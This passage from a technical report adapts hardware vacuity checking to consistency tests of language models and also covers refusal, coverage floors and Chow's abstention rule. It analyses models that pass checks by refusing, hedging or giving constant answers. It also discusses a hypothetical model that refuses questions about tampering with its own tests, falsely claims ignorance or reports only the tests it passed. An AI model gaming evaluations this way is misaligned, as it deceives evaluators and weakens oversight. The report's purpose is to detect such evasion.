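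One of their case studies shows what the narrower method can miss. They checked a floating-point multiplier against a formula requiring, roughly, that an operation that starts with two valid inputs has a valid output. The antecedent does occur, so the narrower method found nothing wrong. The thorough check tried 24 replacements, and the formula still held after 20 of them. From these 20, Purandare and Somenzi found that the environment failed to set one of the multiplier's inputs, and that an overflow could make the leading bit of the exponent wrong. They also found that the output was valid whatever the inputs were. This was not an error in the multiplier, but it made the formula's antecedent unnecessary, which allowed them to strengthen the formula.

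The broader test also produces useless reports. Purandare and Somenzi give an example from the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which people around a table share one chopstick with each neighbour. Each philosopher is thinking, holding the left chopstick, holding the right one, or holding both. One formula requires that two neighbours never hold the same chopstick, and in it a philosopher holding the right chopstick is in the state "right" or the state "both". If the model stores each state as two yes-or-no variables, one per chopstick, the variable for the left chopstick makes no difference to this condition. The vacuity check reports that variable, but removing it gives an equivalent formula, so the engineer learns nothing. Purandare and Somenzi consider such reports acceptable in a careful check, and judge that most vacuous passes lead to better verification.

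Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015), in *Vacuity in practice*, cite studies in which users did not regard every vacuity as a problem. They also note that some definitions make vacuity slow to detect, so a user may wait a long time for results that don't interest her. They propose looking only for temporal antecedent failure, which extends antecedent failure to conditions that unfold over several steps, such as a request followed by a cancellation. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem, and detecting it adds negligible running time.

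IBM's claim that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem is compatible with the later complaints about noise, because Beer and colleagues used a narrow test. An antecedent that never occurs is nearly always a surprise, since an engineer who expected this would be unlikely to write the condition. An unnecessary antecedent is easier to explain as harmless. Armoni and colleagues prefer to report both kinds and let the user decide which alerts to ignore.

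### Subformulas that occur more than once

The true-or-false test works on one occurrence of a subformula at a time. It can go wrong if a subformula occurs several times with different polarities and the engineer replaces all the occurrences together. For example, in the requirement "whenever the alarm is on, it is still on at the next step", the first mention of the alarm has negative polarity and the second has positive polarity. Replacing both with true, or both with false, gives a formula that always holds. The test would then mark the alarm as irrelevant in every system, even though the alarm is the only thing the requirement describes.

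Armoni and colleagues solve this with trace vacuity. They let the replacement be true at some steps of a run and false at others, and call the subformula irrelevant only if the requirement holds under every pattern of values. A pattern that is true at one step and false at the next breaks the alarm requirement, so the alarm is relevant. To run the test, the model checker replaces the subformula with a new variable that can take either value at each step, then checks the result once.

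Trace vacuity also prevents unrelated additions to the model from changing the verdict, as they can under the 1997 definition. Suppose the alarm is always on. Any formula about the alarm alone then has the same truth value at every step, so it can replace "alarm" without breaking the requirement, and the 1997 definition counts the requirement as vacuous. If the engineer adds an unrelated blinking light to the model, "the light is on" becomes a possible replacement. It breaks the requirement whenever the light goes off, so the requirement no longer counts as vacuous. The two definitions differ only where polarities are mixed, so the simpler test remains correct for single occurrences.

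Armoni and colleagues recommend checking single occurrences of a subformula as well as all its occurrences together, since either check can find vacuity that the other misses. In "at every step, if p then p", replacing every p with the same formula never changes the result, but replacing just one could make the formula false. In "p holds now, and p holds whenever q does", replacing the second p has no effect if q never holds, but replacing both could make the formula false.

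Others have continued to adjust the definition. Gurfinkel and Chechik showed that trace vacuity again becomes sensitive to irrelevant details in logics that can also require some future to be *possible*. They proposed a more robust version, which is harder to compute in general but no harder than ordinary model checking for several useful classes of formula. In *Semantic Vacuity*, Petric Maretic, Torabi Dasthi and Basin (2015) object that under existing definitions, rewriting a formula without changing its meaning can change the verdict. They also note that no definition is universally accepted. *Timed Vacuity*, which extends the idea to time limits, reports that most industrial model-checking tools still include vacuity detection.

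### Checking a specification before there is a system

All these tests need a system as well as a formula. Sometimes engineers write the specification first, and a program may even build the system from it automatically. Fisman and colleagues developed a test for this stage. They call a formula inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. One of their examples says that if the arbiter is busy, a grant eventually follows, and if it is not busy, a grant eventually follows:

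□(busy → ◇grant) and □(not busy → ◇grant)

Whether the arbiter is busy makes no difference, so the two halves together mean just □◇grant. This redundancy is obvious here, but an engineer can easily miss it in a long specification with many related signals.

A formula is inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues prove that, as long as systems may have more than one run, such a formula always has a subformula that is irrelevant in every system that satisfies the formula. If instead each subformula mattered in some satisfying system, those systems could be combined into one that can start in any of them. The combined system would satisfy the formula, and every subformula would matter in it, so the formula would not be inherently vacuous. A program can therefore detect inherent vacuity by checking whether replacing one subformula leaves the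 formula's meaning unchanged. This takes at most an amount of memory polynomial in the formula's length, the same bound as for checking whether any system could satisfy the formula.

### Changing the system instead of the formula

Vacuity checks change the formula and keep the system fixed. To measure specification coverage, an engineer or a program instead makes small changes to the system and checks whether it still satisfies every formula in the specification. If it does, the specification does not cover the part that changed. Purandare and Somenzi compare this to testing manufactured chips, where engineers measure how many possible faults a set of tests would detect.

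In the arbiter that never receives a request, coverage reveals the same problem as a vacuity check: the engineer can delete every grant from the system, and the request formula will still hold. But coverage can also reveal problems when the formula holds non-vacuously. Suppose an arbiter issues two grants after each request and none otherwise. Requests occur, and grants depend on them, so both parts of the formula matter. But if the engineer deletes the second grant, the formula still holds, because it requires only one. The second grant may be a mistake that the specification should forbid, or a feature that it should require.

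## Applying the vacuity test to consistency requirements

Hardware engineers test for vacuity in formulas about one run at a time, whereas consistency requirements compare runs, which makes them hyperproperties. There appears to be no published theory of vacuity for hyperproperties. The rest of this section applies the hardware test to consistency requirements by hand, so this application has not had the scrutiny the hardware results have had.

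The replacement theorem, which lets an engineer try only true or only false in place of a subformula, also holds for formulas that begin with "for all runs" or "there exists a run". The same proof works because these quantifiers, like "and" and "or", never become harder to satisfy when the part they govern holds more often.

### Refusing models and the no-contradiction requirement

In "if … then" form, the no-contradiction requirement is

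∀S ∀p ∀p′: if asserts(p, S), then not asserts(p′, not-S)

where S ranges over the statements in the evaluator's test and their negations. To find out whether the consequent matters, she replaces it with false. "If A, then false" is the same as "not A", so she gets

∀S ∀p: not asserts(p, S)

The altered requirement is that the model never asserts anything. The refuser satisfies it, so it meets the original requirement vacuously. This is antecedent failure, as with the arbiter that never receives a request. A model that answers yes to "Will the bill pass?" and no to "Will the bill fail?" meets the original requirement but not the altered one, so its pass is not vacuous.

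The evaluator can also replace the antecedent with "true". The requirement then becomes that the model never asserts the negation of any statement on her list. Since every statement on the list is the negation of another one, this again means that the model asserts none of them, so both replacements detect the same models.

The vacuity test works only if "for every S" is part of the formula. Suppose the evaluator tests one statement at a time, starting with "The bill will pass", and the model consistently predicts that it will. The model never asserts that the bill will fail, so the evaluator can replace "asserts(p, S)" with true and the requirement still holds. The test reports a vacuous pass, although the model answered both questions and did not contradict itself. The same thing happens with every consistent model, because if no two runs contradict each other about S, then either no run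 asserts S or no run asserts not-S. Either way, one half of the formula makes no difference to whether the requirement holds.

This example also shows that one result about single-run formulas does not extend to hyperproperties. Fisman and colleagues proved that if every system satisfying a formula does so vacuously, some subformula is irrelevant in all of those systems. For the requirement about the bill, which half is irrelevant depends on whether the model predicts success or failure. Their proof combines several systems into one, but combining a model that predicts success with one that predicts failure produces a contradiction.

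### Constant models and the paraphrase requirement

The paraphrase requirement is

∀p ∀p′: if question(p) means the same as question(p′), then answer(p) = answer(p′)

Replacing the consequent with false gives a formula that no model satisfies, because p and p′ may be the same run and every question means the same as itself. The search for antecedent failure therefore never finds a problem, even if the evaluator left out all reworded questions. To detect this omission, the evaluator has to search separately for two runs whose questions have the same meaning but different wording.

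Replacing "means the same as" with true is more useful. The altered formula is true when all the model's answers are the same, so every constant model satisfies it. The refuser also satisfies it if the evaluator counts a refusal as an answer. A constant model gives the same answer to paraphrases only because it gives the same answer to everything. The arbiter that issues grants in rotation, whether or not anyone asks, is similar.

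Beer and colleagues did not count this kind of pass as vacuous, but Kupferman and Vardi did. An engineer may want such an arbiter, but an evaluator is unlikely to want a model that gives every question the same answer, so Kupferman and Vardi's broader test is the better choice for the paraphrase requirement. It can still wrongly flag a perfect model if the right answer to every question is yes, because that model also gives the same answer throughout. The evaluator then needs to add questions whose right answer is no.

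### Handling "the same answer"

It is harder to test whether the individual answers matter. If the model answers only yes or no, "the same answer" is a biconditional, which combines two implications:

if yes(p) then yes(p′), and if yes(p′) then yes(p)

Both yes(p) and yes(p′) occur once as an antecedent and once as a consequent, so neither has a single polarity. Replacing all four occurrences with true, or all four with false, gives a formula that every model satisfies. Gurfinkel and Chechik give a similar example from branching-time logic, which describes several possible futures. Their formula holds when p is true in every possible next state or false in every possible next state, so it requires agreement without fixing the value. They note that the usual definition of vacuity is not well suited to deciding whether p matters in this formula.

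One solution is to replace the occurrences one at a time. If the evaluator replaces only the first yes(p) with true, the first implication becomes yes(p′). Since every question counts as a paraphrase of itself, the altered requirement is that the model answers yes to every question, so always-yes satisfies it. If she replaces only the first yes(p′) with false, the altered requirement is that the model never answers yes, so always-no satisfies it. A model that answers yes to some questions and no to others satisfies neither altered requirement.

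The other solution is trace vacuity, which Armoni and colleagues designed for mixed polarities. Adapted to sets of runs, it would have the evaluator label the runs yes or no in every possible way and check whether paraphrases always receive matching labels. If the test contains two runs with the same question, some labelling gives them different labels, so the answers count as relevant even when the model is constant. This verdict is defensible, since changing one of a constant model's answers would break the requirement, but it does not help an evaluator find constant models, and for that she needs the single replacements.

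Testing one replacement at a time also takes little computation, whereas testing all occurrences together can be much harder. *LASA* (2025), which describes a system that uses language models to write security properties for chips, restates the known result that in CTL, a branching-time logic, deciding whether a subformula with several occurrences matters is co-NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

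### Stated probabilities

The same test works on the probability requirement. For the negation check, the formula is

∀p ∀p′: if p and p′ give probabilities x and y, and question(p′) is the negation of question(p), then x + y = 1

If the evaluator replaces "x + y = 1" with false, the formula holds exactly when the model never gives probabilities for both a question and its negation. The refuser satisfies it, and so does a model that answers "Will the bill pass?" but refuses "Will the bill fail?"

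Replacing "is the negation of" with true in the negation check means that any two probabilities the model gives must add up to 1. Pairing a run with itself gives 2x = 1, where x is that run's probability, so every probability must be 50%. A forecaster that always answers 50% therefore passes the negation check vacuously. Replacing "implies" with true in the consequence check means that no probability may be higher than any other, so all of them must be equal. Every constant forecaster therefore passes this check vacuously.

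### Witness formulas

Each altered formula yields a witness formula when the evaluator negates it:

| Requirement | Replacement | Altered formula | Witness formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contradiction | Consequent by false | The model never asserts anything | Some run contains an assertion |
| Paraphrase | "Means the same as" by true | All answers are the same | Two runs have different answers |
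| Negation | "x + y = 1" by false | No question and its negation both get probabilities | Some question and its negation both get probabilities |
| Negation | "Is the negation of" by true | Every stated probability is 50% | Some stated probability is not 50% |
| Consequence | "Implies" by true | All stated probabilities are equal | Two stated probabilities differ |

Consistency requirements begin with "for all runs", but every witness formula begins with "there exists". To require non-vacuous consistency, the evaluator needs both. She can still write a single formula, since, as Beutner, Carral and colleagues (2022) note in *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications*, HyperLTL is closed under conjunction. With two witness runs q and q′, the formula has the form

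∃q ∃q′ ∀p ∀p′: (q and q′ are witnesses) and (p and p′ are consistent)

A model that meets this combined requirement may stop meeting it when runs are removed. If a developer trains the model to refuse more often, its remaining answers stay consistent, but the only witnesses may disappear. This partly closes the loophole for refusing models, because a model can't keep meeting the requirement by replacing its assertions with refusals until none are left.

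### What a finite test can refute or confirm

Two contradictory transcripts are enough to show that a model violates the no-contradiction requirement. But an evaluator sees only a finite number of runs, and consistent answers in those runs can't confirm that the model meets the requirement, because the next answer may contradict an earlier one.

The reverse is true of a witness formula. One transcript with an assertion confirms that the model asserts something, but no number of refusals can prove that it never will. Under the definitions Beutner and colleagues use, the witness formula expresses a hyperliveness property, which means that any finite set of finite traces can be extended to a set that satisfies it.

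Finite testing can therefore refute the combined requirement by finding a contradiction, and confirm the witness part by finding a witness, but it cannot confirm the whole requirement. If a model has refused 10,000 questions, those refusals do not establish whether it meets the combined requirement.

The evaluator can still draw a statistical conclusion. If a model answers 1% of questions chosen at random, the chance that it refuses 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 refusals in a row, she therefore has reasonable evidence that it answers fewer than 1% of questions of that kind. She can also limit the requirement to a fixed list of questions and the replies she has recorded, and then settle both parts completely, but only for those replies.

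### One witness or an answer to every question

A single assertion somewhere is a weak condition. A stronger one is that for every question, there is some context in which the model answers it:

∀p ∃p′: question(p′) = question(p), and p′ contains an answer

A model can meet the condition "for every question, there is a context in which the model answers" even if it refuses ordinary users, as long as it answers each question when a second prompt tells it not to refuse. Although the formula begins with "for all", removing runs can make it false, because a run may be the only one that answers its question. A finite test may also fail to settle whether the condition holds, since the evaluator must cover every question to confirm it and must rule out an answer to some question in every context to refute it.

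The order of the quantifiers also affects whether a program can find contradictions in the requirements themselves. A formula is satisfiable if some non-empty set of runs satisfies it. Finkbeiner and Hahn worked out how hard this is to decide in HyperLTL:

| Quantifiers | Example | Deciding satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Only ∀, or only ∃ | Consistency alone, or a witness alone | PSPACE-complete |
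| ∃ first, then ∀ | Consistency with a witness | EXPSPACE-complete |
| ∀ first, then ∃ | An answer to every question in some context | Undecidable |

PSPACE problems need memory at most polynomial in the length of the formula, while EXPSPACE problems may need exponential memory. With a fixed limit on the number of "for all" quantifiers, the EXPSPACE case drops to PSPACE. Consistency between pairs of runs needs only two such quantifiers, so adding a witness makes the problem little harder.

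The second case is decidable. If some set of runs satisfies the combined requirement, so does the set containing only its witnesses q and q′, because deleting its other runs can't create an inconsistency. A program therefore needs to consider only the four ways of choosing p and p′ from those two runs.

When "there exists" comes after "for all", each run can require another, without end. Beutner and colleagues give an example with agents that pass on data. Each agent receives data exactly once and sends it one step later, when another agent must receive it. Since no agent can receive data twice, the chain needs infinitely many agents. Finkbeiner and Hahn use similar chains to encode Post's correspondence problem. The problem is to decide, given a set of dominoes with a word on each half, whether some row of them, with repeats allowed, spells the same text along the top and bottom. No algorithm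 can do this for every set of dominoes.

This result matters less for a model that gets one prompt and gives one reply, because requirements on such runs need no temporal operators. Beutner and colleagues show that satisfiability is decidable when a formula's only temporal operator is "at the next step", and formulas with no temporal operators are a simpler case of this. Undecidability becomes a concern when the requirements describe conversations of unlimited length. Even then, a program may be able to determine whether a particular formula is satisfiable. In *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) present a tool that translates HyperLTL formulas into first-order logic and uses existing solvers. They found it particularly useful for proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. An evaluator could use such a tool to discover, for example,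 that "answer every question in some context" conflicts with "never answer questions about making weapons".

These results all concern whether *any* system could meet a requirement. Checking whether a given system meets it is a separate problem, called model checking, for which algorithms exist. An evaluator would not detect degenerate models from a satisfiability check alone, because a refusing model is enough to make a consistency requirement satisfiable.

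### The same problem in neural-network verification

Researchers who verify smaller neural networks have already met constant models. They want a classifier to be robust, meaning that small changes to an input don't change its class. The classifier is globally robust if this holds across the whole input space:

∀x ∀x′: if the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, then class(x) = class(x′)

This is the paraphrase requirement with "close to" in place of "means the same as". *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that if the inputs are real numbers, only constant classifiers are globally robust in this sense, however small ε is. If a classifier labels one input *a* and another *b*, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and two points close enough on either side of the change violate the formula.

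Testing a sample of inputs can easily miss the violation. Izza and Marques-Silva trained a one-input classifier on five examples. It labelled all five correctly and changed class at about 0.6946, while the nearest training example was at 0.7. An evaluator who tested only the training examples would conclude that no change smaller than 0.0054 could alter the predicted class, which is true at those five points but false for inputs closer to 0.6946.

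The paraphrase requirement is less restrictive because sameness of meaning is transitive. If A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Closeness isn't transitive, so a chain of small steps can connect any two inputs. An evaluator who accepts rewordings that mean *almost* the same could create a similar chain between questions with different right answers, and only a model that gave every question in the chain the same answer would pass.

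Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, recognize the problem and call networks that give every input the same label degenerate. Their solution is to apply the requirement only where the network is confident:

∀x ∀x′: if x and x′ are close and confidence(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′)

Confidence is the probability that the network gives its top class. A useful classifier can satisfy this formula if its confidence is low near the boundaries between classes. But a network whose confidence never exceeds κ also satisfies it, by antecedent failure, and so do constant networks, as before. Another variant lets the classifier abstain where its top two classes are nearly tied and relaxes the requirement there. A classifier that always abstained would pass for the same reason as a language model that always refuses.

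The witness formula for the confidence version is that some input has confidence above κ. Checking this is especially relevant when κ is very high. Athavale and colleagues tested the fairness of a network trained on COMPAS data about defendants' risk of reoffending, by checking whether changing a person's recorded ethnicity could change the network's prediction. With κ at 0.99 the verifier reported a counterexample, and with κ at 0.999 it proved the network fair, after almost three hours. The counterexample suggests that the network's confidence can exceed 99%, but not that it can exceed 99.9%. If it can't, the proof is vacuous, and searching for an input with confidence above 99.9% would determine whether this is so.

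Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, weaken the requirement further, so that it applies only if the network is confident about both inputs. They reason that an operator can send low-confidence results to a human, so a change to an uncertain prediction may do no harm. They also report that proofs usually get faster as the confidence threshold rises. With the 2024 version of the requirement, a proof for an aircraft collision-avoidance network took 6,742 seconds at a threshold of 0.7 and 182 seconds at 0.99. They attribute the trend to the smaller region of inputs that the verifier has to prove robust. That region would be empty if the network never reached the threshold.

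Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, compute the lowest confidence at which a classifier is robust to a given change, instead of choosing a threshold in advance. They measure confidence as the gap between the scores of the top two classes and exclude constant classifiers by assuming that every class has at least one input. The lowest threshold is easier to interpret than a pass at an arbitrary one, because the evaluator can compare it with the confidence the network actually shows. A network that never reaches that threshold is not robust in any useful sense.

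### Models that escape the vacuity test

The witness formulas exclude models that never answer or never vary their answers, but a model can satisfy them with very few answers. Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 questions and their negations, 2,000 in all. The model gives 80% to "Will the bill pass?" and 20% to "Will the bill fail?", then refuses the other 1,998. It has made an assertion, given two different answers, and assigned probabilities other than 50% to a question and its negation. If refusals don't count as mismatches, it passes every check non-vacuously after answering 0.1% of the questions. The evaluator could require a witness for each pair, but the model would then have to answer even when it lacked the information to do so.

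A model can also pass the vacuity test while answering every question. For example, a forecaster that treats every basic question as a coin flip passes all ten of the checks that Paleka and colleagues used. The witness formulas don't exclude it either, because its probabilities vary, even though it uses no information about any of the events.

The vacuity test can miss hedges because it relies on existing labels of what each reply asserts. If a judge wrongly labels "Possibly, possibly not" as an assertion that the bill will pass, the hedging model provides the witness for the no-contradiction requirement. If the model answers other questions with a second hedge, such as "There are strong arguments on both sides", and the judge labels it as a different answer, the model also provides the witness for the paraphrase requirement. The test can't reveal the judge's mistake because it alters the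 formula without changing the labels.

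## Requiring answers without punishing honest ignorance

A model that answers two questions out of 2,000 and refuses the rest can pass every consistency check non-vacuously. The obvious remedy is to require more answers. Answer coverage is the share of questions that a model answers and does not refuse:

coverage = questions answered ÷ questions asked

The model that answers two questions in 2,000 has a coverage of 0.1%. The refuser has a coverage of 0%, as does the hedger if the evaluator counts a hedge as a failure to answer. Requiring a minimum coverage prevents models from passing by refusing, because a model that keeps replacing assertions with refusals will eventually fall below the minimum. The requirement doesn't exclude constant models (always-yes, always-no and always-50%), because they have full coverage.

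It is safer for an evaluator to set a minimum share of completed checks than a minimum share of answered questions. Suppose she requires answers to 50% of the questions, and the model answers every question about whether a bill will pass but refuses every question about whether it will fail. The model meets the requirement, but she can't complete a single negation check. The expected-evidence check compares four forecasts, so a model can answer three of every four questions and still leave every such check incomplete. Requiring completed checks is more demanding, because a model that refuses 20% of questions at random will complete only about 64% of the two-question checks and 41% of the four-question ones.

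### Error and coverage

In machine learning, selective prediction means letting a model decline to answer. The usual aim is to make the answers it gives as accurate as possible while limiting how often it refuses. If the model can estimate its chance of being right, it should answer the questions it is surest of and refuse the others.

Suppose a model is given 100 questions and accurately estimates its chance of getting each one right. That chance is 95% for each of 40 questions, 80% for another 30, 60% for another 20 and 30% for the last 10. The table gives the expected results as the model answers more of the questions.

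| Questions answered | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those at 95% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Those at 80% or more | 70% | 62 | 8 | 11% |
| Those at 60% or more | 90% | 74 | 16 | 18% |
| All | 100% | 77 | 23 | 23% |

The curve of error rate against coverage rises to the right. A model whose confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones has a lower curve, even if it is no more accurate when it answers every question.

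Real models can become much more accurate on the questions they answer by refusing others. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read a language model's internal activations as it worked through a problem and estimate the chance that its final answer would be right. If the estimate fell too low, the model stopped and gave no answer. On a set of olympiad problems, a Qwen model was 43% accurate when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it was 91% accurate on the rest, compared with 75% for the best rival method. Out of 100 problems, that is about 9 right answers and 1 wrong one, instead of 43 right and 57 wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

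The error rate alone isn't enough to judge a model that can abstain, because the model can lower it by answering less. If the model answers nothing, its error rate per answer is undefined, and some other measures of error are zero. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) counts an error only when an attacker makes a classifier give a wrong label instead of abstaining. A classifier that always abstains therefore has no errors, so the paper also tracks how often its classifier abstains.

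The same work contains an argument against requiring full coverage. Balcan and colleagues consider an attacker who can shift a classifier's internal representation of an input any distance, but only in a random direction. They prove that if the classifier must always choose between two or more classes, the attacker succeeds nearly half the time on at least one class. If the classes are well separated, a classifier can resist the attack by answering "don't know" to anything far from its training examples. Requiring an answer to every input would rule out this defence.

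### Chow's rule

One way to balance errors against refusals is to put a price on errors. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −L and abstaining scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, exactly when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, call this value Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper by Chow. With L = 1, a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, and answering pays when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With L = 3, it pays above 75%. The scores for the 100 questions are as follows:

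| Questions answered | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only those at 95% | 38 | 36 | 32 |
| Those at 80% or more | 62 | 54 | **38** |
| Those at 60% or more | 74 | **58** | 26 |
| All | **77** | 54 | 8 |

The best score in each column is in bold. With L = 1, the model should refuse only the ten questions it has a 30% chance of answering correctly, and with L = 3 it should also refuse the twenty it has a 60% chance of getting right.

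Davidov and colleagues use a scoring scheme equivalent to Chow's, but on a different scale. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns a fixed reward r. In the simplest version of their method, the model abstains when its chance of being right is below r, which is Chow's rule. Adding L to each of Chow's three scores and then dividing by 1 + L converts them to this scale, with r = L ÷ (1 + L), and neither step changes which choice is best.

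The evaluator can use this rule without seeing the model's confidence. She only has to mark the answers, and a model that is trying to score well will apply the threshold itself. She also doesn't have to guess in advance how many questions the model should answer. A model that has more knowledge will answer more questions than one that has less, and both can be applying the threshold correctly.

Chow's rule doesn't exclude the refuser, which always scores 0. With L = 9, the refuser would beat a model that answered all 100 questions and got 23 wrong, which would score 77 − 9 × 23 = −130. This is reasonable if a wrong answer really does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, but it means the refuser comes last only when the other models answer accurately enough, and refuse selectively enough, to score above zero. The rule also describes the best choice for a given score, but training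 a model on that score can lead to other behaviour, such as a drift towards refusing everything.

### Two ways a coverage floor can fail

A fixed coverage floor doesn't depend on which questions the model refuses. Suppose an evaluator requires a model to answer at least 90% of 1,000 questions, of which 900 concern arithmetic and capital cities and 100 concern whether the model has tampered with its own tests. The model can pass by answering the 900 and refusing the 100. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can do sums and answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The system never makes anything up, and it would meet any coverage floor if the test contained enough sums.

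A floor can also force a model to guess. If the model in the table has to answer all 100 questions, the last ten are expected to add three right answers and seven wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. An evaluator could find this inconsistency by comparing the replies, but if she required both an answer and consistency, a model that did not know the date could still pass by picking one and repeating it. The user would then be worse off, because the differing replies were a visible sign that the model was guessing.

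Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests already encourage such guesses. Most give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is Chow's scoring with L = 0, so the threshold is also 0. Any answer with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that admits ignorance will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking scheme might still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with some invented facts. This shows which behaviour the tests reward, but not how much of the guessing in current models results from those rewards.

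"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. This formula is Chow's rule solved for the penalty, so a 50% target gives a penalty of 1 and a 90% target gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that abstains often and one that abstains rarely may each be following the best policy for a different penalty, so if the penalty isn't stated, their ranking depends on what each assumed it to be.

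A coverage floor encourages guessing, as binary grading does. While the model is below the floor, each extra answer helps it pass, and wrong answers carry no penalty. Lowering the floor reduces the pressure to guess but allows more refusals on the questions that matter. No single floor avoids both problems, because the right coverage depends on how much the model knows about the questions it is asked. At a target of 75%, the right coverage in the example is 70%, but with harder questions it might be 10%.

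### Answering when it knows

What the evaluator wants is for the model to answer whenever it knows:

∀p: if the model knows the answer to question(p), then p contains an answer

This condition permits honest ignorance but forbids a model from withholding what it knows. A model that knows nothing satisfies it trivially, and should, because it has nothing to withhold. However, applying the condition requires finding out what the model knows, and evaluators can use consistency tests precisely because those tests don't require access to the model's beliefs. Chow's rule doesn't refer to beliefs, but it requires the evaluator to mark replies against the right answers, which she may not have.

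The simplest partial remedy is for an evaluator to set a minimum answer rate for each topic instead of one for the whole test. A model that refused only the questions about tampering, a tenth of the test, would answer 90% of questions overall but 0% on that topic. To set each minimum, the evaluator needs some idea of how much the model should know about the topic. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a developer with access to the training data can make a rough estimate. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method, in which the share of examples that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, they expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A minimum much above 80% would then mostly produce guesses. The estimate doesn't help with questions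 that a model can answer by reasoning, and a minimum for each topic still lets the model choose which questions within the topic to refuse.

### Questions with known answers

The evaluator can mix in questions whose answers she knows. After the model has refused some of them, she can ask those again and tell it to answer, as in the two-pass test described earlier. Suppose each question has four options and the model gets 70% of the refused questions right on the second pass. Blind guessing would get 25% right. If the model had the correct answer to some of these questions and guessed blindly on the rest, it had the answer to about 60% of them, because 60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40% is 70%.

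That estimate is rough, because a model may be able to rule out two options but not pick the right one from the rest. Chow's threshold is a better comparison. If the evaluator announced a penalty of L = 1, the model should have refused only where its chance of being right was below 50%. If it then answers the refused questions and gets 70% right, most of them were worth answering. The model either withheld answers it could have given or underestimated its chance of being right, and in both cases it refused more than the scoring justified.

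She can also vary the confidence target. The example model should answer 100 questions at a target of 0, 90 at 50%, 70 at 75% and 40 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and suggest checking it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets. The target of 0 reveals the most about a refusing model. The instruction then amounts to "make your best guess", and a wrong guess carries no penalty, so a model that still refuses must have a reason other than ignorance, such as a rule against discussing the subject.

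These tests reveal something about the remaining questions only if the model treats both kinds alike, and it may be able to tell them apart. For example, the date shows that nobody can yet mark an answer about a vote in 2028, unlike one about a vote in 2019. A model that is withholding an answer can also give a wrong one when pressed, which the evaluator would mistake for ignorance.

### Refusals that conflict with answers

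Some refusals conflict with the model's own answers, so an evaluator can find them without an answer key. If the model answers "Will the bill pass?" but refuses "Is the bill going to pass?", ignorance can't explain the refusal, because both questions have the same answer. Counting such refusals as inconsistencies removes the advantage of answering one wording out of ten and refusing the other nine.

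The evaluator can also require answers to other questions when they follow from the answers she already has. A model that gives 80% to the bill's passing can give 20% to its failing. A model that has given probabilities for A and for "B given A" can multiply them to get one for "A and B". Working backward may give only a bound. A model that gives 30% to "A and B", for example, is committed only to at least 30% for A, and may have no basis for an exact figure.

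This rule can penalize honest models whose chance of being right is near the threshold. When L = 1, a model with a 49% chance of being right on one wording and 51% on another should refuse the first and answer the second, but the evaluator would count that as a fault. A model can also pass by refusing both wordings, so the rule rewards more thorough refusal. The rule therefore works better with a coverage floor than alone, but even together they allow a model to refuse every wording of a whole group of related questions, as long as it answers enough of the others.

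### Whether a refusing model is dishonest

So far, this report has treated refusing as a defect because it leaves the evaluator without information. People who design honesty tests disagree about whether it is also a failure of honesty.

On one view, a model that refuses to answer is not being dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, intending someone to accept it as true, and a refusal makes no statement about the matter. People also keep silent for good reasons. A doctor who won't discuss her patients is not lying, and she can say openly that she is withholding something.

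On the other view, honesty includes a duty to share what one knows, at least when someone is relying on it. An accountant who finds a fraud and leaves it out of her report deceives her client, even if every sentence in the report is true. An evaluator who asks a model whether it has tampered with its tests is in a similar position to the client, since the information matters to her and she may have no other way to get it.

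A model that says "I won't answer that" is telling the truth, and the evaluator knows the question remains open. "I don't know" is also a claim about the model itself. If the model does know, the claim is false, and it is a lie under the definition Ren and colleagues use if the model intends the evaluator to believe it. The first view is therefore convincing for open refusals but doesn't justify false claims of ignorance. In practice, the evaluator sees the same answer whether "I don't know" is true or false.

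Open refusals can also mislead if the model uses them selectively. A model that reports every test it passed but declines to discuss the others may give readers a false impression, even though each reply is accurate.

### How honesty benchmarks score refusals

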